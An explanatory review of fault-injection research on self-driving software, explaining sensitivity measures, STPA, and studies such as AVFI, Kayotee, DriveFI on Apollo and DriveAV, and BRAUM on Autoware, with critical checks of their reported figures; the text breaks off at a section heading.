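# Which faults make a self-driving system crash: sensitivity analysis and the search for critical components

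## Faults, driving systems and how sensitivity is measured

A self-driving system consists of the computers and programs that drive a road vehicle in place of a person. Many times a second, it uses neural networks, filters, maps and control programs to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Any of these parts can go wrong. A stray particle can flip a bit in a processor, a programmer can leave a bug in the planning code, or an attacker can feed a sensor false readings. Many such faults have no effect that a passenger would notice, but some end in a crash. Sensitivity analysis tries to tell these cases apart by estimating how much more likely an unsafe outcome becomes when a particular part goes wrong in a particular driving situation.

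Researchers mostly identify the faults that make a self-driving system crash by fault injection, in which they corrupt a running system on purpose, usually in a simulator, and watch what the car does. Duplicating every computation in a car would be expensive, so engineers need these results to judge where protection is worth its cost.

### From sensors to steering

The older design is the modular stack, a chain of separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the raw data. Localization software combines these data with a map to work out where the car is, while perception software picks out lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A prediction program forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. The planner then computes a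 trajectory (a path with a timetable), and a control program turns it into steering, throttle and braking. A researcher can read the values passed from one program to the next, or replace them with wrong ones, at every step in the chain.

In an end-to-end model, one neural network (or several that developers train together) covers most of the chain. Early systems went directly from camera to steering wheel. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term more broadly, to any learned system whose parts developers optimize together for the final driving task. UniAD, a much-cited network from 2023, still has recognizable stages for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road and predicting motion. Unlike in a modular stack, training adjusts all of these stages to improve the final plan. When such a model fails, the stage at fault can be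 harder to find.

Most current end-to-end models output a trajectory rather than steering and pedal commands. According to Guan and colleagues, this is practical because developers can train trajectories directly on recorded drives, and software can check them against road edges, obstacles and comfort limits before the car moves. A steering command alone is much harder to check because its effect depends on how the vehicle is already moving. End-to-end models, like modular stacks, therefore usually rely on a conventional controller to follow the trajectory. *Beyond Planning* (2026) lists the common types of controller for modular stacks, from simple geometric rules to model predictive control, which repeatedly solves a small optimization problem covering the next moments of driving.

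A common type of controller, the PID controller, computes a correction from the current gap between a target and a measurement, the accumulated sum of past gaps, and the rate at which the gap is changing. The accumulated sum matters for fault studies because one badly wrong speed reading can keep affecting the throttle after the reading itself has gone. TCP, the baseline driving model in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), uses one PID controller for steering and another for throttle and brake, then blends their output with commands that the network predicts directly.

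*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines the default PID controller of Bench2Drive, a benchmark of simulated routes. In some scenarios, the controller overwrote the model's steering in more than half of all frames, and this intervention accounted for a large share of UniAD's reported performance. A researcher who injects a fault into a network under such a controller could see the car drive safely and wrongly conclude that the network tolerated the fault.

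A few networks have no separate controller. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes conditional imitation learning, in which the network maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. The first whole-vehicle injection experiments used a network of this type.

### From fault to accident

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. Under these definitions, the failure of one component is a new fault for the next. Because driving software is a long chain of components, it is simpler to use "fault" only for the original cause and "error" for every wrong value that follows from it. A hazard is an unsafe state of the car, such as following too closely or leaving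 the lane, and an accident is the harm that a hazard can lead to.

An invented example shows all four. A car drives at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind a van. A particle strikes the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the perception network and flips one bit of the number that holds the van's distance. This flip is the fault. In the standard 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of the exponent turns 40 into 80, which is an error. The planner then computes a faster trajectory and the controller opens the throttle, so their outputs are also errors. Suppose the wrong distance lasts several seconds, and the gap shrinks until the car could no longer stop in time if the van braked hard. This is the hazard. If the van does brake hard, the car hits it, which is the accident. If the van turns off at the next exit instead, the hazard ends without an accident.

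The outcome depends heavily on the error lasting several seconds. A transient fault affects one computation or one frame. If the next camera frame arrives a fifteenth of a second later and yields 40 metres again, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared has added only 0.13 metres per second to the car's speed. A persistent fault keeps affecting later frames. The same bit flip in a stored network weight would be persistent, because the program uses the damaged weight for every frame until something reloads it.

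In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues list further causes. The accidental ones include ageing circuits, supply voltages set too low, bad weather in front of a camera and software bugs. The malicious ones include manipulated images, poisoned data and deliberate bit flips in memory. An accidental bit flip and a malicious one may do exactly the same damage; they differ in whether chance or an attacker determined which bit flipped and when.

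Many errors vanish before they reach the steering or the pedals, an effect known in injection studies as masking. Avizienis and colleagues explain that redundancy, planned or unplanned, may supply the right value anyway, or the program may overwrite the wrong value or never need it. If the particle in the example had hit the lowest bit of the number, the distance would have been off by about four millionths of a metre. The car's mass also limits the effect of errors, since a single bad command barely changes how the car moves.

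Masking also depends on where the error starts. Wan and colleagues injected single bit flips into a simulated drone and found that flips in perception did less harm than flips in planning or control. When a cell in the drone's three-dimensional map was corrupted, the many correct cells around it compensated for the error, while the later stages had little redundant information. Because they tested only one typical routine per stage, and on a drone, the result is stronger evidence that redundant information masks errors than it is for any ranking of car parts.

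Some of the errors that survive are easy to notice. If a program crashes or hangs, a supervising program can react, perhaps by stopping the car. In silent data corruption, the program keeps running and produces a wrong output without any alarm. The 80 metres in the example would be a case of this.

Error-correcting memory is a standard defence against bit flips. It stores a few check bits beside each block of data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits. When the processor reads the block, a circuit recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches gives the position of a single flipped bit, which the circuit flips back. Two flipped bits produce a pattern that fits no single position, so the circuit can report the error but cannot correct it. Three or more flips may go undetected. The protection also covers only stored data. If a bit flips inside an arithmetic unit during a calculation, the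 memory stores the wrong result with valid check bits.

### Golden runs and closed loops

To tell whether an injected fault changed anything, researchers compare the result with a fault-free run of the same scenario, called the golden run. If the test only replays recorded sensor data, they can compare only the system's outputs, because the car's commands can't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the commands move the simulated car and so change what its sensors pick up next. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes this cycle for an end-to-end model. The network predicts waypoints, a controller derives a series of commands from them and applies only the first, and the network then receives new input from the car's new position.

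Errors can shrink in this loop, because new images show that the car has drifted and the next plan corrects its course. They can also grow, if the car drifts into situations that the training data hardly covered. Open-loop tests cannot show either effect, so they are weak evidence about hazards. Security research has a similar gap. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that some studies count an attack as successful once the perception network misclassifies an object, and that few establish whether the car then does anything dangerous. A misclassification is an error, but whether it leads to a hazard also depends on much of the rest of the driving system.

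### Which situations make a command unsafe

A test campaign also needs a list of driving situations, and these are endless. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to draw up such a list by reasoning before anyone runs a simulation. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, lay it out in four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that would lead to them under worst-case conditions. One hazard in the handbook is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. "Brake failure" would not qualify, because it is a possible cause of a hazard and does not describe the state of the whole vehicle.
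2. The analyst draws the system as a set of feedback loops, with controllers, their commands and the information that comes back.
3. For each command, the analyst works out the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. The analyst looks for reasons why the unsafe command might occur, from a broken part to a mistaken requirement.

In the third step, whether a command is unsafe depends mostly on its context. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that issues the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The same command would be harmless if the vehicle were stationary. The handbook distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the table below applies them to braking, using invented contexts.

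| How the brake command is unsafe | Example of a context |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it | A stationary car blocks the lane ahead |
| The system gives it | The road is clear and a lorry follows closely |
| The timing or order is wrong | The command comes after the gap has become too short to stop |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The brakes release while the car is still closing on the one ahead |

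The method does not assume that a part has broken. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software interpreted false signals from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The signals were a known effect of unfolding the legs, but the software requirements did not mention them. A fault-injection study can use the method to choose which driving states to simulate, but not to estimate how often a fault in each state would lead to a hazard.

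### Putting a number on sensitivity

Ordinary reliability figures have the opposite weakness. A mean time between failures says how often a processor goes wrong, but as Wan and colleagues point out, it does not capture how errors spread through the rest of the system. A useful measure of sensitivity has to include both the part and the situation. For a part i and a driving state s, it is

Sᵢ(s) = P(hazard | fault in i, state s) − P(hazard | no fault, state s)

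where P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". Injected runs supply the first term and golden runs the second. The subtraction matters because cars get into hazards without any fault. If a car ends up too close to another in 2% of golden runs of some scenario and in 12% of runs with a planner fault, S is 0.10, and the fault is answerable for those ten percentage points only.

Small values of S take many runs to measure. At S = 0.001, a thousand injections produce one extra hazard on average. If 3,000 injected runs produce no hazards, this shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of a hazard per run is below about 0.001. Repeating that many runs for every combination of part, bit and driving state is impossible, so later studies inject selected faults, chosen for example by using Bayesian models to predict which will be dangerous or by ranking network weights. Some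 use variance-based indices to estimate how much each fault contributes when several act together.

For accidental faults, the risk from a part is its fault rate times its average sensitivity:

Riskᵢ = λᵢ × Σₛ p(s) Sᵢ(s)

Here λᵢ is the rate at which part i develops faults, and p(s) is the share of driving time the car spends in state s. The formula assumes that faults occur one at a time and independently of the driving state.

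In an invented example, part A fails 10 times per million hours of driving and has a mean S of 0.001, so it causes 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 hazards per million hours. Part B fails only 0.1 times per million hours, but its S is 0.5 in every state, so it causes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. B causes five times as many hazards as A, even though A fails a hundred times as often and would rank first in a list ordered by number of repairs.

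The same two parts can rank differently when an attacker causes the faults. Suppose A's S is 0.8 in a rare state, perhaps merging into a tight gap, that takes up 0.1% of driving time, and about 0.0002 in all other states. The mean is still 0.001, and the accidental risk is still 0.01 hazards per million hours. But an attacker who can cause a fault in A, and can tell when the car is merging, can raise the probability of a hazard by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for B, so A is now the more critical part. The right measure for a malicious fault is the largest S that the attacker can reach, which does not depend on fault rates.

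The phrase "can reach" matters in that definition because an attacker who can corrupt A but doesn't know what the car is doing gets only the average of 0.001, and would do far better with B. A well-informed attacker can also aim for the worst bit within a part, whereas accidental flips are spread over millions of bits, most of them harmless.

Software bugs fit the accidental formula badly. Leveson and Thomas object that software does not fail in the random way that probability calculations require, because a bug is always in the code and takes effect whenever the right situation comes up. An experimenter can still inject a bug's effects and measure S, but the rate λ would be largely a guess, so risk estimates of this kind are more trustworthy for hardware than for software.

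### AVFI and Kayotee

Earlier researchers had tested components such as perception networks in isolation. AVFI, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector, was an early attempt to test the whole loop from sensor to moving car. A University of Illinois group presented it at a workshop in 2018. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) connected the tool to CARLA, an open driving simulator, and to an imitation-learning network that drove with a single forward-facing camera.

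AVFI could alter camera images, lidar and GPS readings or the car's measured speed. It could flip bits or hold them at a fixed value, for instance in a command sent from the network to the car. It could also delay, drop or reorder messages, and add noise to the network's weights. The tool scored each campaign by the share of missions the car completed in time, by traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and by the time from the fault to the first violation, which indicates how long a safeguard would have to react.

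The published results were preliminary. Sensor faults made mission success more variable. Violations per kilometre rose significantly as the network's commands reached the car later, even though every delayed command had been correct when the network produced it. The longest delay the paper discusses is 30 frames, or 2 seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres in that time.

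*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) was a collaboration between members of the Illinois group and engineers at Nvidia. They considered the driving agents in earlier injection studies too simple, with too few sensors, to represent a production system, so they tested Nvidia's own modular stack in its DriveSim simulator. Kayotee injected errors at several levels. At the lowest, it flipped one or two bits in the results of individual GPU instructions. Higher up, it could randomize, hold constant, scale or withhold the outputs of software modules, such as lane coordinates, an object's class or the speed value inside a PID controller. It could also corrupt the final commands to the car. Comparing the levels shows whether the hardware, the software or the motion of the vehicle masks an error.

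The GPU injections don't cover faults in cache, main memory or register files, which the team assumed error-correcting codes protect. The team also flipped each bit in a value that an instruction had just written, which skips any masking in the underlying circuits. Hazard rates from such injections would therefore overstate the danger of an average particle strike.

In closed-loop tests, no two runs are quite alike, even without a fault. The Kayotee team synchronized the simulator with the driving software to reduce this variation, and counted a value as wrong only if it fell outside the range that the golden runs had produced. Jha and colleagues counted the car as breaching its safety envelope when the distance to the point of collision became shorter than the stopping distance. The stopping distance is the ground the car covers while the system perceives a danger and responds, and while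 the car brakes. At 55 miles per hour, braking alone takes at least 64 metres. An alert human needs about 1.75 seconds to perceive the danger, which adds another 43 metres, whereas a computer that processes 15 frames per second would add less than 2 metres. The team counted a shift of more than half a metre relative to the lane centre as a separate breach.

There is no public figure for how often Nvidia's system breached either limit, because proprietary restrictions kept every numerical result out of the paper. The team said it would move Kayotee to Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, where it could share its results.

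## Single faults that cause collisions in Apollo and DriveAV

The promised Apollo results came in June 2019, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tried a new tool, DriveFI, on Apollo 3.0 and on DriveAV, Nvidia's own modular stack, and this time published numbers for both systems. The software they tested is now more than seven years old. They examined whether one wrong value, lasting a single camera frame, can make a car crash. Random injection found no such case. When they used a statistical model to choose the fault and the moment, they found 460 in Apollo.

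The team ran DriveAV on three simulated freeway routes in Nvidia's DriveSim and Apollo on three simulated city routes in CARLA. The cars had two cameras and one lidar, and the slowest sensor delivered 7.5 frames per second. Each DriveAV drive had 500 camera frames, which the researchers call scenes, and each Apollo drive had 2,400, which is a little over five minutes at that rate. The test car never changed lanes. Because no vehicle followed it, a fault that slammed on the brakes could not cause a rear-end collision, so the results probably understate the danger of braking faults.

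### Safety potential

To choose a moment, DriveFI needs a measure of how much room the car has left. Jha and colleagues call this the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as passengers would still find comfortable. The car is safe as long as δ is above zero. The team computes one value of δ along the direction of travel and one sideways. They treat the lane boundaries as objects, so leaving the lane also makes δ negative.

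For d_stop, they assume that the car brakes at a constant rate with the steering wheel held still. Its position (x, y) and heading θ then depend on its speed v, its steering angle φ and the distance L between its axles:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v tan φ) / L

A program solves these equations numerically until the speed reaches zero. On a straight road, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the initial speed and a is the deceleration. The equations leave out skidding, slopes and weather.

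The effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second, about 75 miles per hour, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 33.5²/12, or about 93.5 metres. If a fault adds 3 metres per second squared of acceleration for one frame of 0.133 seconds, the car gains 0.4 metres per second and its stopping distance grows by about 2.25 metres. A safety potential of 20 metres would fall to about 17.75, but one of 2 metres would fall to about −0.25, and comfortable braking would no longer stop the car in time.

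Jha and colleagues introduce their method with a similar scene. A car cuts in and reduces the potential from 20 metres to 2, the tool raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collide. At the 30 frames per second they assume for that scene, one frame of the extra acceleration in the calculation above would add only about 0.56 metres. That is less than the 2-metre margin, so the frame rate alone can determine whether a one-frame fault is dangerous.

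The measure is approximate. A negative potential does not make a collision certain, because a car can usually brake harder than is comfortable. But d_stop leaves out the distance the car travels before the brakes come on, which Jha and colleagues had included in Kayotee. At 33.5 metres per second, the car travels about 4.5 metres during a delay of one frame, more than twice the margin in the example.

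The definition of d_safe is also loose. In one place it is the distance the car can travel without a collision, and in another it is the distance to the nearest object. These distances differ a lot in ordinary traffic. A car following another at 40 metres on a motorway is much closer than its stopping distance, but it is normally safe because the car ahead also needs room to stop. If d_safe were the gap between them, the following car would have a negative potential before any fault occurred.

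### A causal model copied from the software

DriveFI uses a Bayesian network to predict the effect of a fault. This is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Each node has a formula for the probability of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). DriveFI's nodes represent the objects and lanes that the software has recognized, the planner's raw commands, the PID controller's smoothed commands and the car's measured motion.

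The team took the arrows from the architecture of the driving software rather than inferring them from data. An arrow runs from the planner to the controller because the controller reads the planner's output, but none runs back because the planner does not read the controller's output within the same frame. This approach is reasonable because one module can normally affect another only through the messages it sends. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (2023) applies the same reasoning. It uses a data-flow graph as a causal graph, and an engineer estimates each node's formula by observing the node's inputs and outputs. Such a graph misses some influences, such as when two modules compete for time on the same processor.

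Driving is a closed loop, but a Bayesian network cannot contain loops. DriveFI therefore copies the graph for three successive frames, k−1, k and k+1, and adds arrows from each frame to the next. This turns the loop into a chain through time, and the result is called a dynamic Bayesian network.

Each node's value is a weighted sum of its parents' values plus normally distributed noise. The team estimated the weights from fault-free runs and from runs with random faults, repeating each fault 20 to 50 times. They needed the faulty runs because some variables hardly change in normal driving, so their influence is hard to estimate from fault-free runs alone.

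The do-operation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets the throttle to the faulty value, deletes the arrow from the planner to the throttle, and leaves all the other arrows in place. A pedestrian ahead of the car stays where she was in the golden run, and the model computes how the extra throttle changes the car's speed. The arrow has to be deleted because, in normal driving, a wide-open throttle goes with an empty road, since the planner accelerates when nothing is in the way. If the faulty throttle value were treated as an ordinary observation, the model would infer that the road was empty and predict no danger.

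Fault injection performs this operation on a running program. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) defines an intervention as forcing a variable to a value while the mechanisms behind the other variables continue undisturbed. DriveFI first intervenes in the model, which takes much less computation, and then repeats only the promising cases in the simulator.

The search starts with a golden run of each drive, in which the tool stores every variable at every frame. For each frame k and each candidate fault f, the program sets the affected variable to its faulty value and keeps the golden values of all variables that the fault cannot reach. It then computes the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at frame k+1. The equations of motion turn these into a new stopping distance and a predicted potential, written δ̂. The program puts the fault on its critical list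 if

δ > 0 in the golden run, and δ̂ ≤ 0 under do(f).

Finally, the tool injects the listed faults in the simulator, one per run. At this stage the team counts a hazard if the car comes within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or strays more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. These outcomes therefore do not depend on whether the model's predictions were right.

### Random faults and compensation

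As a baseline, the team injected random GPU bit flips into DriveAV, as in Kayotee, 800 times in each of the three freeway drives. A mismatch between driver versions prevented the same test on Apollo. Of the 2,400 injections, 1.9% (about 46) silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and another 7.35% (about 176) made the driving software crash or hang. None of the injections led to a hazard.

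With zero hazards in 2,400 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.125% per injection, at 95% confidence. None of the 46 corrupted commands caused a hazard, but that sample is so small that as many as 6% of such corruptions could be hazardous. The team did not worry much about the crashes and hangs because they expected backup systems to take over, but they report no test of such a takeover.

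Jha and colleagues also conclude from these runs that perception is more resilient than the other modules. They report that 0.02% of the GPU injections led to a misclassified object and none of these errors changed a command. But 0.02% of 2,400 runs is less than one, so the percentage must be of some other total, and it is unclear how many cases support the conclusion. A few misclassifications lasted several frames, up to eight, or just over a second.

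The researchers then bypassed the hardware and overwrote the outputs of software modules in both systems. They defined 41 types of fault, each of which gave a particular variable a particular wrong value, for example by setting the throttle to full or making an obstacle disappear. They only doubled or halved speeds, positions and accelerations, because the software might have recognized a more extreme value as an error. Faults lasted either one frame or 10 to 100 frames (roughly 1.3 to 13 seconds).

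One-frame faults at random moments again caused no hazards. Longer faults with random values pushed the cars towards the limits. In Apollo, the largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.7 metres, close to the limit of 0.8, and the smallest gap to an obstacle shrank from 8.7 to 8.0 metres.

The team gives several reasons why the cars coped so well with faults. Sensor fusion uses Kalman filters, which blend each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, and the PID controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. Many scenes also had nothing nearby to hit. The most interesting reason is that the car compensates for a fault by braking or steering afterwards.

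In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, or 4 seconds. The car sped up, and the software responded by braking. To measure the response, they calculated the difference between the total brake commands in the faulty run and the golden run. The difference grew until frame 232 and then levelled off, which means the car was braking normally again. Braking can compensate only if the car has room to stop. In an Apollo run with the same number of throttle faults, starting at frame 400, the car could not stop in time and reached an unsafe state. Working with a different driving system, Autoware, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) also caution in *BRAUM* that a corrupted command may do no harm because later commands correct it.

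### Selected faults

The team ran the Bayesian search only on Apollo. The search selected 561 faults from 295,200 candidates, which covered 41 fault types in each of 2,400 scenes from each of three drives. The researchers injected the selected faults one at a time, for a single frame each, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. Those 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations.

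The first city drive had no critical scenes because the other vehicles stayed in other lanes. The second had about 21 and the third about 47. Many of these scenes occurred when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. The search chose faults that removed or misclassified the pedestrian in the first case, and faults that made the car accelerate in the second. The third drive also had critical scenes in turns. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle ahead when it loses the lane markings, so losing them was dangerous only in a turn with no vehicle to follow.

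These numbers help explain why the random tests found nothing. If the 460 were the only hazardous faults among the 295,200 candidates, a random draw would hit one about once every 640 tries. A random bit flip is even less dangerous, because it usually fails to change any command. Multiplying 1 in 640 by DriveAV's 1.9% gives about 3 in 100,000. This estimate is rough, because it mixes two systems and treats every corrupted command as one of the 41 extreme types. But at anything like that rate, 2,400 random injections would almost certainly find no hazard.

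Since no golden run ended in a hazard, the sensitivity S is about 0.82 for the selected faults and close to zero for faults at random moments. An attacker could exploit the high sensitivity to the selected faults. The Illinois group's overview, *Autonomous Vehicle Resilience*, also lists RoboTack, malware designed to attack the same two systems.

The 82% covers only the faults that the search selected. It doesn't measure how many hazardous faults the search overlooked, and a few hundred random runs could easily miss faults that turn up once in 640. A summary table in the paper also lists hazard rates of 0.36 and 0.20 for the second and third drives, which are incompatible with 460 hazards from 561 faults. The same two numbers appear in reverse order in the neighbouring column, so this may be a copying error.

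The cars' median closest approach to obstacles fell from 11.19 metres in the golden runs to 0.32 metres with the selected faults. The size of this drop is puzzling, because at 50 kilometres per hour, one frame of 3 metres per second squared of extra acceleration would lengthen a car's stop by less than a metre. For faults of this kind, something must have prolonged the effect after the injected frame. Perhaps the controller's accumulated sum kept the throttle open. Jha and colleagues do not trace what happened in those later frames.

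### Two rankings of Apollo's components

The paper ranks Apollo's components in two ways, and the results look almost contradictory. The first ranking uses the module vulnerability factor. To compute it, the team corrupts one module's output and measures the share of runs in which the car comes closer to an obstacle or strays farther from the lane centre than in any golden run. The second ranks the outputs by their share of the 561 critical faults.

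| Corrupted output in Apollo | Runs outside the golden range | Share of the 561 critical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 46% | 1.4% (lane violations) |
| Lane classification | 43% | 2% (lane violations) |
| Obstacle classification | 10% | 15% (class after sensor fusion) |
| Throttle | 7% | 24% (collisions), 1.4% (lane violations) |
| Input to the PID controller | not given | 18% |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a bad outcome. In the golden runs, Apollo never strayed more than about 0.34 metres from the lane centre, so a steering fault that moves the car 0.4 metres from the centre counts towards the vulnerability factor. A hazard requires 0.8 metres, so many of the steering faults may have been harmless.

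The factor would also be above zero without any faults, because a fault-free run compared with 50 golden runs would have about a 2% chance of setting a new extreme on each of the two distances, or up to 4% in all. The throttle's 7% is not far above that.

Timing and duration matter too. The vulnerability factor comes from faults injected at random moments, some lasting many frames, long enough for a steering error to carry the car sideways. The Bayesian search used one-frame faults at moments when the safety potential was already small. In these city drives, the potential was mostly small because a pedestrian was ahead, and the quickest way to use up the remaining distance is to speed up or fail to brake. This favours faults in the throttle, the controller input and the obstacle class. Drives with more empty bends would probably have moved lane classification up the second list.

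The two percentages are shares of different totals. Steering's 46% is a share of the runs in which steering was wrong. The throttle's 24% is a share of all critical faults, not the probability that a throttle fault causes a collision, and it depends partly on how many of the 41 fault types involve the throttle. Neither ranking includes the rate at which each component develops faults, so neither estimates the risk from accidental faults. The second ranking is the better guide to which outputs need a check in the moments before a possible collision.

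DriveAV was also vulnerable to faults in steering and throttle, but not to faults in lane classification or faults that removed obstacles. Jha and colleagues attribute this resilience partly to a component that Apollo lacked, a separate neural network that detects free space on the road. If the object detector loses a pedestrian or gets the distance wrong, the planner has another source of information about where the car can go. This gives some of the benefit of redundancy without a complete second object detector.

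The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the detector's effect from other differences. DriveAV drove on freeways in one simulator and Apollo in cities in another, and the team acknowledges that the scenes and the tracking of obstacles over time also played a part. Repeating the same drives with the free-space network switched off would have been a better test. The team never ran the Bayesian search on DriveAV, so there is no evidence on whether a well-timed single fault could make it collide.

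### How much time the selection saved

Jha and colleagues claim that their method is 3,690 times faster than exhaustive testing. One Apollo drive has 98,400 combinations of fault type and scene. At nine minutes per run, testing all of them would take 615 days, and dividing this by the four hours that the Bayesian search took gives 3,690. (In another passage they put the exhaustive search at 272 days, without explaining the difference.)

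The four hours cover only the selection of the 561 faults. Simulating them to find out which were hazardous took about 54 hours more. The faults also come from three drives, while the 615 days cover only one. Testing all three drives exhaustively would take 1,845 days, or 44,280 hours. Selection and simulation together took about 58 hours, which is about 760 times faster.

This leaves out the time spent training the network. If the team repeated each of the 41 fault types 20 to 50 times, at nine minutes per run, the training runs alone took between 123 and 308 hours. The speed-up would then be between 120 and 245 times. The team could reuse some of this training in later searches, but only while the driving software stayed much the same. The speed-up is also measured against exhaustive testing, which the team notes is the worst case, since ordinary injection studies take samples. A speed-up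 of a hundredfold or more is still enough to make this kind of test practical.

### What the model leaves out

The network's weighted sums describe driving software only crudely, because the software is full of thresholds. Suppose a planner brakes at 4 metres per second squared whenever an obstacle is less than 50 metres away, and otherwise does not brake. If a fault changes the measured distance from 49 metres to 51, the braking stops completely. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data between 0 and 100 metres would predict that braking drops by only about 0.12 metres per second squared, so the search would probably reject this fault. Categories such as "pedestrian" and "vehicle" fit even less naturally into a weighted sum.

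Jha and colleagues chose this form because it stays numerically stable when probabilities are very small and simplifies training. But the search makes little use of the probabilities. It takes the most likely speed and position and checks whether the resulting potential is negative. It rejects a fault with a predicted potential of +0.1 metres, however uncertain the prediction is. If the aim is to find as many hazardous faults as possible, ranking the candidates by the probability of a negative potential seems better.

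The model also predicts only one frame ahead. It assumes that the car's next state depends only on the previous state and the recorded variables, and that the weights are the same at every moment, whether the road is curved or straight. An object tracker that drops a pedestrian only after several missed detections does not fit these assumptions, and neither do errors that build up slowly in a controller. Predicting only one frame ahead can also produce false alarms, because the car may compensate in later frames. This is one likely reason 101 of the 561 selected faults caused no hazard.

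The model's weaknesses don't cast doubt on the 460 hazards, because the team observed those in the simulator. The weaknesses mostly affect the faults that the model rejected, so the evidence that the other 7,132 scenes are safe is weaker.

### Later extensions and criticisms

Several later tools also select faults but replace the Bayesian network. DELFASE, by Sedaghatbaf and colleagues, explores the possible faults with generative adversarial networks, which are neural networks trained in competition. According to *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), DELFASE covers more critical faults than random sampling but can only select from a list defined in advance. DriveFI is also limited to a predefined list, and its 41 fault types do not include a speed reading that is off by 10% or simultaneous faults in two modules.

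*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares FADE, a guided search for sensor faults, with a random version of the same tool. FADE found more safety violations in Apollo in the same scenarios, so selecting faults helps even without a Bayesian network. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) presents STAFI, which selects both which bits to flip in a driving network and when to activate the fault.

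*Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with DriveFI, uses a different measure of danger. It counts the safe paths open to the car over the next few moments. The threat from another road user is the number of paths that would open up if that road user were gone, divided by the number on an empty road. Suppose an empty road offers 100 safe paths, current traffic leaves 40, and removing one lorry would raise this to 70. The lorry's threat is then 0.30. This measure captures a situation that a distance margin can miss, where the car has plenty of room to brake but nowhere to swerve. It could replace δ in the same kind of search, though the paper does not present it as a correction to DriveFI.

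The random tests may understate the danger of faults that last longer than one frame. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues object that recent vehicle studies neglected faults inside the neural networks. When they corrupted randomly chosen network weights for a whole drive, some runs ended in hazards. They tested other driving systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the one-frame faults in DriveFI were harmless at random moments largely because they were so brief.

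Another limitation is that the DriveFI team ran both systems on desktop-type machines. DriveAV ran on a development platform instead of the car computer Nvidia designed it for. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) argue in *FaultGene* that simulation alone misses effects of the real hardware, such as irregular timing. They ran a newer modular stack on small embedded computers connected to CARLA. When they dropped 10% of the camera frames, the car still completed about 94% of its runs behind another vehicle, but only 55% of its overtaking runs. DriveFI's six drives contained no overtaking, so its list of critical scenes may lack some of the most sensitive ones.

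## How errors travel through Autoware

Most of the faults that Jha and colleagues injected at random had no visible effect, and their experiments showed only roughly where the errors disappeared. To find exactly where, Gan and colleagues, in BRAUM (2022), followed errors through Autoware, an open-source modular stack, until each one reached the steering and pedals or vanished. They then used the results to decide which programs to protect.

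Autoware runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), where each algorithm is a separate program, called a node, that exchanges messages with other nodes. The nodes and their messages form a graph that leads from the sensors to the actuators, the devices that move the steering, throttle and brakes. The team ran Autoware in the CARLA simulator and injected 14,196 faults over 30 days. The study covered 23 nodes, nearly all of them except the user interface and other tools for the simulator. The node names come from an older generation of Autoware that its developers have since replaced.

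To imitate hardware errors, the injection tool paused a node, flipped one random bit in a random processor register and let the node continue. To imitate software bugs, it added a random error to a node's output. To imitate attacks, it overwrote the outputs that an attacker might target. For these attacks, it changed an object's class in perception, deleted the box that marks the object in the image, or added a box of 240 by 240 pixels where there was no object. In localization, it moved the car's estimated position by 5 to 300 metres, and in planning it did the same to the car's planned position. Gan and colleagues call the localization and planning attacks a best effort, because published examples are rare.

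### Tracing an error back from the command

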